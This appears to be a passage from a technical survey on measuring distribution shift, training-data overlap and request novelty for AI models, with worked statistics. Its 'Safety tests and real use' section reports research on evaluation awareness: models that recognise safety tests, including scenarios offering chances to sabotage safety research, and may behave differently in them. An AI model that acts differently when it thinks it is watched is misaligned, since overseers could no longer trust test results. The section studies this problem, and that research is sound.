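Suppose 10 of 1,000 training points each have a weight of 90.1 and the other 990 each have a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 81,190, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/81,190, or about 12. The 1,000 training points therefore predict deployment performance about as precisely as 12 points drawn from deployment. An estimated success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 deployment points.

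*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends using fewer features to raise the effective sample size. This makes the weights more even, but it can discard the feature that determines whether the agent succeeds.

Reweighting fails for inputs that can occur in deployment but never in training, because the ratio is infinite and there is no training result to weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) therefore limits the method's guarantee to cases where every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in training.

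The effective sample size does not reveal this failure. Suppose half of deployment is completely new and the other half matches training exactly. Every training point then has a weight of 0.5, so 1,000 points still have an effective sample size of 1,000. The average weight does reveal the failure, because it is 0.5 when it should be 1. One can only give a range for performance on the uncovered part. If 8% of requests lie outside the support and the agent solves 54% of the rest, its overall success rate could be from 50% to 58%.

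### Comparing embeddings without a classifier

Maximum mean discrepancy compares average similarities. Given a function k that scores how similar two embeddings are, its square is

MMD² = average k within training + average k within deployment − 2 · average k between them

If the datasets match, items are as similar across them as within them, and the result is close to zero. Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that the user must choose a fixed representation and that the result has no natural unit. In their tests on research papers, a small neural network distinguished the topics in every trial for all five pairs, while the standard version of this measure succeeded in 88 to 100% of trials.

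Another approach divides the embedding space into regions. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) group the baseline data into clusters and assign each new text to the nearest one. They then compare the share of texts in each cluster between the two datasets, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the two sets of shares lie from their average. Adding clusters made the measure more sensitive, but the gains levelled off between 6 and 10 clusters. The method can miss new kinds of requests because it assigns every text to an existing cluster, however far away it is.

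### Safety tests and real use

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, but a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently during the test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, and measure it with a version of the classifier test that uses a language model as the classifier.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluation or deployment. The AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) puts the human ceiling at about 0.92. An AUROC of a implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)), so 0.83 implies a distance of at least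 about 0.42 between the evaluation and deployment transcripts.

*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each proprietary family did best. When six models judged deployment transcripts produced by the same six, the identity of the writing model explained 11% of the variation in scores. A judge's scores may therefore reflect which model wrote a transcript as well as whether it came from a test. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages did not remove the effect, so the team recommends using deployment transcripts from the same model family as the judge.

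Tests may differ from real use in their tasks or in their simulated surroundings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rerunning real tasks in their test environment. They took the tasks from their own institute's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, as summarised by a language model. When models were shown one real session and one rerun, the best identified the rerun 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models could still tell that scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. More realistic software cannot remove that difference, because the tests are meant to cover situations that rarely arise in ordinary use.

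The gap is much larger for traditional tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. By the bound above, the total variation distance between each group and real use is at least 0.93.

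The team's alternative takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these as evaluations, almost the same as for real use. This is weak evidence that the two sets match in other respects, because GPT-5.2 was looking only for signs of testing. For coding agents, the team made a more direct comparison by asking a model to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. The model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of cases when another model invented the results of the agent's commands. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original conversation, the code, past command results and read-only network services.

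Deployment can differ from a simulation even when the prompts are similar. When Williams and colleagues used their simulations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, their worst estimate was 21 times too low. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. If the software had been simulated perfectly, they estimate that the change in prompts alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

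The choice of prompts matters more when the prompts are old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were within a factor of about three on average, but errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most closely tied to agents, which WildChat hardly covers.

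Some developers instead count how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the language model Beam does so about as often in most of its safety tests as in deployment. The report cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. For instance, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 27% of OpenAI's tests for scheming, but identified nearly all of them as tests when asked.

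### Real and simulated users

Developers also use language models to simulate users in training and testing. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 such simulators with real people on coding and writing tasks. For each task, they took 5,000 WildChat conversations, extracted the users' goals, and had each simulator pursue them. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and gave feedback. The team embedded these descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters, and compared the shares of real and simulated behavior in each cluster.

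| Compared with real users | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |

The first row shows the divergence the method finds between two groups of real people. Even the best simulators diverged about nine times as much on coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike messages and added too many thanks and greetings.

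A linear classifier separated real from simulated users with 91 to 99.6% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82 for every simulator. When the team embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, the divergences were low because the shared topics hid the difference in behaviour.

### When formatting gives the answer away

A classifier may also tell two datasets apart by their formatting, which is a real difference but does not show that the tasks differ. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 relied heavily on cues such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

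Devbunova tested for this problem by varying format and purpose separately. The classifier was a probe, a simple model trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Standard training used benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of matching length. Paired training used all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation".

| Prompts | Purpose | Standard training | Paired training |
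|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. Making user requests more formal without changing their structure had almost no effect. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the purpose, but both sets of user requests came from the same collection, ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content instead.

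Larger models seem to rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain their verdicts. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% for models near 12 billion. The larger models more often cited the prompt's purpose or a benchmark they remembered. The reasons models give may not be their real ones.

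*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, and differ only in whether their wording signals a test or real use. None of the pairs come from the four datasets used to test the probe.

The company with the coding agent could start by training a second classifier on format alone, using features such as length, line breaks and the presence of code blocks. If this classifier does nearly as well as the full one, the full classifier's accuracy is little evidence that the tasks themselves differ. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate measures of change in vocabulary, in sentence structure and in what the same words mean, which would help to locate the difference.

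The company could then have a language model rewrite both the practice tasks and the logged requests in one common style, and train the classifier again. Rewriting only one set would introduce a new difference in style that the classifier could use to tell them apart. As a baseline, the company could run the same test on two random halves of the practice tasks, where accuracy should be about 50%. Much higher accuracy would suggest a mistake, such as copies of the same task appearing in both the classifier's training and held-out data.

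## Estimating overlap when the training data are not public

Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search the data or measure how far a new situation is from them. They have to infer what the data contain from the model's behaviour, similar public data or the developer's reports. If the company with the coding agent built it on another developer's model, the company can search its own practice tasks for the customer-table migration, but not the pretraining text.

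Researchers developed most of the indirect methods to check for contamination in benchmarks, whose items have a fixed text, a known date and a known answer. The methods only partly apply to deployment, because a request in a private log often has no known answer and its exact text is rarely of interest.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular text. Most tests use the probability that the model gives each token, which many commercial services do not reveal. The simplest test is to check whether the text has low perplexity, but this may only mean that the text is plainly worded.

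Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, which looks only at a text's least expected tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that training on the text makes those words more probable. The test computes the log-probability of every token, keeps the lowest k% and averages them:

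Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the E least probable tokens

A score above a chosen threshold counts as a sign that the text was in the training data. With k = 20, the value the team used, a ten-token text gets its score from two tokens. In an invented example, those tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, and the score is −3.9. If training had raised the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the score would be −2.0.

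The team tested Min-K% on Wikipedia pages about events, using 394 pages from before 2017 as training texts and 394 created after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. It reached an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. But the two groups also differ in age, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a test could separate them by recognising whether a page is from before or after 2023, without using the model. When *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applied Min-K% to Wikipedia pages split at random into training and held-out sets, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

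*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for five tests on the Pythia models. The AUROC stayed below 0.6 for every type of text except code from GitHub. The models were trained on most texts only about once, and the held-out texts shared many phrases with the training texts. In an average held-out Wikipedia page, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training set. Changing a few tokens of a training text made the tests classify it as unseen, so the tests are of little use for finding semantic duplicates.

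Newer tests have not solved the problem. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of them on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. They matched seen and unseen texts for wording and, where they could, for date and quality. The best AUROC was 0.68, and Min-K% reached 0.66. Without the matching, a test's AUROC could shift by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. The type of text mattered more than the choice of test. The better tests averaged 0.86 on purpose-written maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. Membership inference may therefore be useful for checking whether a model was trained on a maths benchmark, even though it is weak on web pages.

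### One document or a whole collection

Matching texts after the fact always leaves some doubt about hidden differences. To avoid this, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model with randomly chosen insertions. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one at random and held out the other. The model from the official run, which used the same data without the insertions, served as a reference.

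Comparing a document's probability under the two models gave an AUROC of 0.767 on 4,832 pairs of new documents inserted once. Even with a better reference model than any outsider would have, the comparison caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out ones. A refined version caught 8.8%. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the coding agent's 10,000 requests appeared in the training data. The basic comparison would flag about 4 of them, along with 99 of the other 9,900.

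Evidence adds up quickly over a collection of documents. With 13 matched pairs, the team had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when they used a poorer reference model, the public checkpoint from just before this stage of training. Either way, the tester needs similar documents that are certain not to be in the training data.

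In the same experiment, arXiv papers that the team never inserted still became more probable, by 0.042 in log-probability per token, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper itself added only about 0.023 more. Training on similar texts thus affected the model's predictions more than a single exposure to the exact text. A deployment request almost certainly has no exact copy in the training data, so its novelty depends on similar texts, which membership inference is not designed to find.

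### Items from before and after the cut-off

A model cannot have trained on an item that did not exist when its training ended. If it does much better on items from before that date than on later ones, contamination is a possible reason. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which a user tried GPT-4 on programming problems from the Codeforces website. It solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems and none of the recent ones.

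Live benchmarks make the comparison repeatable by adding new items regularly. SWE-rebench, for example, collects issues (bug reports and feature requests) from software projects on GitHub. An agent has to edit the project's code so that hidden tests pass. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of the 110 issues in the March 2026 set, all created after the model's release. The model solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 similar issues.

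Contamination may not explain most of that gap. Engineers had screened the older issues for clear descriptions and fair tests, and the two sets come from different projects. The newer issues may also involve software versions that are less well covered in the model's training data. That would make them novel, but it wouldn't show that the model had memorised the answers to the older issues.

A comparison model whose training ended before either set appeared can help separate difficulty from contamination. If A is accuracy, the part of the gap that difficulty does not explain is roughly

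(A_old − A_new) for the tested model − (A_old − A_new) for the comparison model

Suppose the tested model solves 60% of old items and 40% of new ones, while the comparison model solves 45% and 35%. Difficulty then accounts for 10 points of the tested model's 20-point drop. This estimate assumes that harder items lower both models' scores equally, which fails if the comparison model is too weak to solve many old or new items.

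A recent date does not guarantee new content. An issue posted in March 2026 may describe a bug that another project fixed ten years earlier, in which case the model may have trained on a semantic duplicate.

### Altered and newly written copies of a test

Researchers can write new items to resemble an old test instead of waiting for them to appear. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, in the style of the benchmark GSM8K. They took unusual care to match its difficulty. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and people given 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

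Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that the gap could also come from an unnoticed difference in difficulty or from models adapting to GSM8K's style.

The lack of a gap doesn't rule out contamination. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the answers.

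GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to produce 50 versions of each. Scores fell for the 25 models tested, which the paper presented as evidence that the models could not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which explained half of these changes.

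Results for later models are mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in graded steps and found that stronger models handled most changes in format and wording. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 52% of its accuracy when researchers distorted competition maths problems in 13 ways. Some distortions scrambled the syntax or encoded the text visually, so the drop mainly reflects trouble reading unusual input.

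Chen and colleagues applied the approach to coding agents. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some of it without changing what it did. The table gives the percentage of issues solved.

| Model | Original | Renamed only | Fully disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
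| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 issues with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7 | Not tested | 42.3 |

Rewording the issues alone made almost no difference, while renaming had the largest effect of any single change. But names carry meaning, so changing a class name from QuerySet to LedgerSuite makes the code harder to follow, whether or not the reader has seen it before.

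To check for this, the team disguised the 110 newer issues too, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. This is only weak evidence that memorisation caused the drop on the older set, because the model solved just 19 of the newer issues, and a proportional drop would have been only four or five. The model also still solved the disguised older issues at twice the rate of the newer ones. Either it could still use much of what it had memorised despite the disguise or, more plausibly, the newer issues are harder.

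### Asking for details that only training could supply

Researchers can also test for memorisation by withholding the information a task requires. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. On popular projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53% according to the paper's text, though its chart shows up to 56%.

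Some of this could be good guessing. About a quarter of the issues mention the right file, although o3 still reached 70% on issues that contained no file paths or import statements. Someone who knows a project well can also often locate a fault from an error message without having seen the fix. Comparing these results with newer issues from the same projects is therefore more informative. o3 scored 59% on the newer issues, 17 points lower, which suggests that it had memorized specific older issues, although the screening of the older issues and later changes to the projects may have contributed to the difference.

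Exact reproduction is stronger evidence of overlap. In another of the study's tests, models saw only the code just before each fix and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. A model might produce a one-line change by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce a long passage that way.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models over up to 15 turns to find out what they could recall about the benchmark's tasks. Given a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition added in another fix. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

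OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were faulty. The faults were unfair tests and unclear instructions, and OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in the first benchmark. A benchmark can therefore be fairly new to a model and still measure its ability badly.

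Memory probes give a minimum estimate of overlap. A model that recites a fix has almost certainly trained on it, but a model that doesn't may still have learned from it, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce such text. The engineer has only just written the customer-table request, so the model has no earlier copy to recite.

### Public corpora as stand-ins

The company could instead search a public corpus and assume that the secret one is similar. Duan and colleagues note that developers commonly collect all the web text they can get, so their datasets overlap even when they compile them separately. But a secret corpus may also contain licensed books, private code, past user conversations and text written by other models. It may also lack public pages that the developer filtered out.

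These differences cause errors in both directions. Let q be the share of requests with no match in the public corpus. Let a be the share of those that do have a match in the secret corpus, and b the share of the publicly matched requests that have none there. The true novelty rate is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

If q is 31%, a is 30% and b is 5% (invented figures), the true rate is about 25%.

Nobody outside the developer can measure a and b, but a trial can use a public corpus, here Dolma 3, in place of the secret one. In the search for 2,000 everyday sentences described earlier, 358 occurred in the Common Pile and 826 in Dolma 3. So at least 468 of the 1,642 sentences missing from the Common Pile were in Dolma 3, which means a was at least 28.5%. Estimating Dolma 3's novelty rate from the Common Pile would have given 82%, when the true rate was 59%.

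Estimates based on public corpora are probably less accurate for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data, because developers often write or generate fine-tuning data themselves. A public corpus may contain thousands of migration guides, but we can't tell from them whether the model was ever trained to perform a migration.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by reporting overlap themselves. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues reviewed the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Only nine developers had published enough for others to judge how far their training data overlapped with public tests. Four had released the training data. The other five, whose models included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, had described their checks and results. Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's account of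 Gemini 1.5 Pro was not detailed enough. The reviewers gave credit for any meaningful report and did not judge the quality of the method.

Some developers have since disclosed more. *Benchmark Contamination*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company filters test items from its training data but accepts that some will get through. For SWE-bench, a Claude model compares each answer with the official fix and scores how likely the answer is to be memorised. According to *Overview*, a companion page, Mythos Preview kept its lead on SWE-bench after Anthropic removed suspect tasks, but the company left out the image benchmark MMMU-Pro because it could not resolve the contamination. Filtering by similarity to the official fix can also remove correct answers that were not memorised, because some bugs have only one sensible fix.

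Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 disclosed more about contamination than the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified is also a disclosure of sorts, since it includes evidence against the company's own model. It gives examples of recalled fixes but no figure for the share of tasks affected.

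Even complete figures would cover only the benchmarks that a developer chose to check. To check its own log, the company would need the developer to run the search, or would have to combine the indirect methods below.

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and ideally a similar reference model | The model probably trained on a collection; for one document the evidence is usually weak | That the text, or a reworded version of it, was absent from training |
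| Items from before and after the cut-off | Model answers and reliable dates | Older items are easier for the model, through contamination or lower difficulty | That the newer items pose new problems |
| Altered or newly written copies | Model answers and copies of equal difficulty | The model depends on something specific to the original test | That the model never saw the original, since a strong model may solve both |
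| Memory probes | Model answers and details that are hard to guess | The model almost certainly trained on the recalled material, if the match is long and exact | That the model learned nothing from material it cannot recite |
| Public corpus as a stand-in | A searchable public corpus | Matching text was publicly available for training | That the secret corpus has no match |
| Developer's disclosure | A published report | The developer found overlap by its stated method | That there are no paraphrases, or no overlap with tests it did not check |

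## Estimating how often unseen requests and scenes arrive

Matching, scoring and comparing datasets describe requests that have already arrived. The company with the coding agent may also want to know how often engineers will send a kind of request that the agent has never received. It can estimate this by counting the kinds that appear exactly once in its log.

### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

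Suppose the company sorts its 10,000 logged requests into types, so that two requests have the same type if they pose the same problem. Adding a column to a table might be one type, and splitting a table on a live system another. The missing mass is the combined probability of all the types that do not appear in the log:

M₀ = the sum of p(x) over all types x that appear zero times in the log

Here p(x) is the probability that a request has type x, so M₀ is the chance that the next request will be of an unseen type. The company cannot add up these probabilities because it does not know what the unseen types are. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after work by Alan Turing, uses only the types that have appeared:

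estimated M₀ = number of types seen exactly once / number of requests

If 1,500 types appear exactly once (an invented figure, like the others for this log), the estimate is 1,500/10,000, or 15%.

To see why, one can remove a single request from the log and look for its type among the other 9,999. The search fails only if that type appeared once in the log. Repeating this for every request gives 1,500 failures in 10,000 attempts. If requests are independent draws from the same distribution, each removed request is a fair stand-in for the next one to arrive.

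The estimate has very little bias. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a bound showing that the bias is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.02 percentage points for 10,000 requests. Random error is larger, with a standard deviation of roughly √(Φ₁ + 2Φ₂)/n, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice. If 1,500 types were seen once and 375 twice, the standard deviation is about half a percentage point, so the true chance is probably between 14% and 16%. Lee and Böhme used an automated search to find better formulas for a given sample. These typically reduced the mean squared error by about a fifth, so the simple ratio is good enough for most purposes.

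A missing mass of 15% is compatible with very different numbers of unseen types. There could be 1,500, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving next, or 1.5 million, each with a 1 in 10 million chance.

### Heavy tails

How quickly the rate falls as the log grows depends on how the probability is spread over the types. If there were about 5,300 equally common types, a log of 10,000 requests would contain about 1,500 one-off types, as the company's does. After 100,000 requests, the chance that the next request is of an unseen type would be below one in a hundred million.

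Real requests are not spread so evenly. A few types are very common, while a huge number of rare types together make up a substantial share of the total. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. In a simple model of one, the number of distinct types grows as the square root of the number of requests n:

D(n) = c√n

The chance that the next request is of a new type is the slope of this curve, c/(2√n). A 15% chance at n = 10,000 requires c = 30.

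| Requests logged | Distinct types | Types seen once | Chance that the next type is unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 0.15% |

A hundredfold increase in data cuts the rate only tenfold, and the company would need 225 million requests to bring it down to 0.1%. If the tail is heavier and the number of types grows as n^0.8, the same increase cuts the rate by a factor of only 2.5. The company can check which curve fits by counting the distinct types after 1,000 requests, 2,000 requests and so on.

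Half of all types in the table appear exactly once, however large the log. Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that with power laws, such as the square-root model, it is common for a constant fraction of items to appear exactly once even as the dataset grows. The rate of unseen types still falls, because the types that appear once make up a shrinking share of all requests.

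### Where the estimate fails

The calculation assumes that past and future requests come from one fixed distribution, but people's use of a system changes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the languages of requests on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, an increase that counting one-off types in April 2023 could not have predicted. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* uses 192 pairings of training and test data from WildChat to examine shifts over time, between user groups and between places.

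The company can test for drift by using the first 5,000 requests in its log to predict the next 500. Under the square-root model, about 21% of requests should be new at that point. If 30% of the next 500 are new, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Requests also arrive in bursts. An engineer who gets a poor answer may send the same unusual request three times in ten minutes. That type of request then has a count of three and is no longer counted as a one-off, although it was new to the agent when it first arrived. Counting the users who send each type, or the sessions it appears in, instead of individual requests reduces this problem.

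Automated use creates much larger bursts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that a single prompt template accounts for 81,196 conversations in WildChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found such large spikes of templated prompts in a larger release of WildChat that it used only conversations from before September 2024.

The estimate can be meaningless if types are defined too narrowly or too broadly. If every distinct wording is its own type, nearly all requests are one-offs and the estimate stays close to 100% for any realistic log. The estimate is close to zero if types are as broad as "database work". Embeddings may not sort requests into clean groups either, because request A can be similar to B and B to C when A and C are not similar. In that case, the company can apply the removal argument directly and count the requests that have no other request in the log above its similarity threshold.

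Removing duplicates before counting makes the estimate 100% regardless of the data, because every remaining item appears once. Chatbot Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to use raw traffic to study repetition.

The most serious mistake is to apply a count from one source to another. If 200 of 10,000 practice tasks are the only ones of their type, there is a 2% chance that the next practice task will be of an unseen type. That figure is almost useless for predicting an engineer's next request, because engineers do not draw their requests from the developer's collection of practice tasks. If the company can search its training data, it should compare the logged requests with that data directly, which does not require the requests and the training data to share a distribution.

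Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by counting facts within the training data and considering new facts from the same source. Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts state a fact that appears only once in the training text, then about half of future posts will state a fact that does not appear there. They prove that a well-calibrated language model must invent facts of this kind at close to the same rate. A model is well calibrated, roughly, if the information it generates with a given probability appears about that often in naturally occurring text. The proof covers a model that generates text without a prompt, so it does not give an error rate for user requests.

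### Repeats in search and chat logs

Several companies and research teams have counted repeated requests. Google publishes a figure for its search engine. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) used queries from ORCAS, a public collection of web searches, to measure how often a service could reuse an earlier answer. Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025), in *TweakLLM*, did the same with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *MeanCache*, had 20 regular ChatGPT users run a script on their own histories, about 27,000 requests in all, and reported only the totals. The table lists these results with the Chatbot Arena figures from Singh and colleagues.

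| Log | Requests searched for a match | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | Google's earlier searches | Not stated | 15% of each day's searches are new |
| ORCAS searches | The same stream of queries | The same question, reworded or not | 30% of queries match no other |
| Chatbot Arena, December 2024 | January 2025 | Identical text | 7.3% of December prompts recur |
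| Chatbot Arena, December 2024 | January 2025 | Identical text or similarity above 0.95 | 9% of December prompts recur |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, half of the log | The other half, stored first | Similarity above 0.8 | 68% have a match |
| WildChat, half of the log | The other half, stored first | Similarity above 0.8 | 40% have a match |
| ChatGPT histories of 20 people | The same person's earlier requests | High similarity in meaning | 31% have a match |

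Much of the variation comes from how many earlier requests were available for comparison. Google receives billions of searches a day, so even a rare query has had many chances to appear before. Gill and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 33% of search queries were resubmissions, while Google's figure implies 85%.

Google's 15% has also stayed steady. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*, Google's John Mueller says the share is always around 15% when Google recalculates it, although he had expected AI systems to raise it. With a fixed distribution of searches and square-root growth, doubling the history should lower a rate of 15% to about 11%. The constant rate therefore suggests that people keep finding new things to search for, which is Mueller's explanation. It could also mean that Google compares each day only with a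 fixed period of past searches.

The Chatbot Arena figures look low partly because they measure the share of December prompts that came back in January, whereas a novelty rate for January would need the share of January prompts that had appeared before. If visitors sent one December puzzle another 500 times in January, that would add one recurring December prompt but 500 familiar January prompts. Singh and colleagues also saw only the traffic that reached models from Cohere, the company where many of them worked, so they missed any repeats sent to other models. Repetition over shorter periods was more common. Removing duplicates from the traffic between November 2024 and April 2025 cut the number of prompts by an average of 20%, and by 26.5% in March.

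The 40% and 68% come from the same method, so the difference must come from the requests. LMSYS-Chat-1M records conversations with 25 models, and people trying out models may well ask stock questions. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the other collection, reports that its users wrote the longest prompts of any dataset it compared, and longer prompts contain more details that can differ. Cheema and colleagues also kept only English requests from LMSYS but mention no such filter for WildChat, which covers 68 languages.

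Templates should raise the share of matches in WildChat, but how much depends on the measure. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed every conversation whose opening request included a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. This cut WildChat by 64%, from 826,319 conversations to 301,396. A request can share a stock phrase with hundreds of others and still fall below a similarity of 0.8 because the rest of its text differs. *Flipping the Dialogue* removed near-duplicates and then split the conversations so that no user appeared in both parts. The seven-word sequences in the two parts' opening requests overlapped by only 4.19%. Much of the repetition in WildChat therefore comes from scripts and from users who repeat themselves.

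People's tendency to repeat themselves also explains how Gill and colleagues could find matches for 31% of requests in such small histories, which averaged about 1,350 requests per participant over 332 days. The participants included professors and graduate students, who may return to the same kinds of task more often than other users. The script also skipped requests longer than 256 tokens. If long requests match less often, including them would have lowered the 31% figure.

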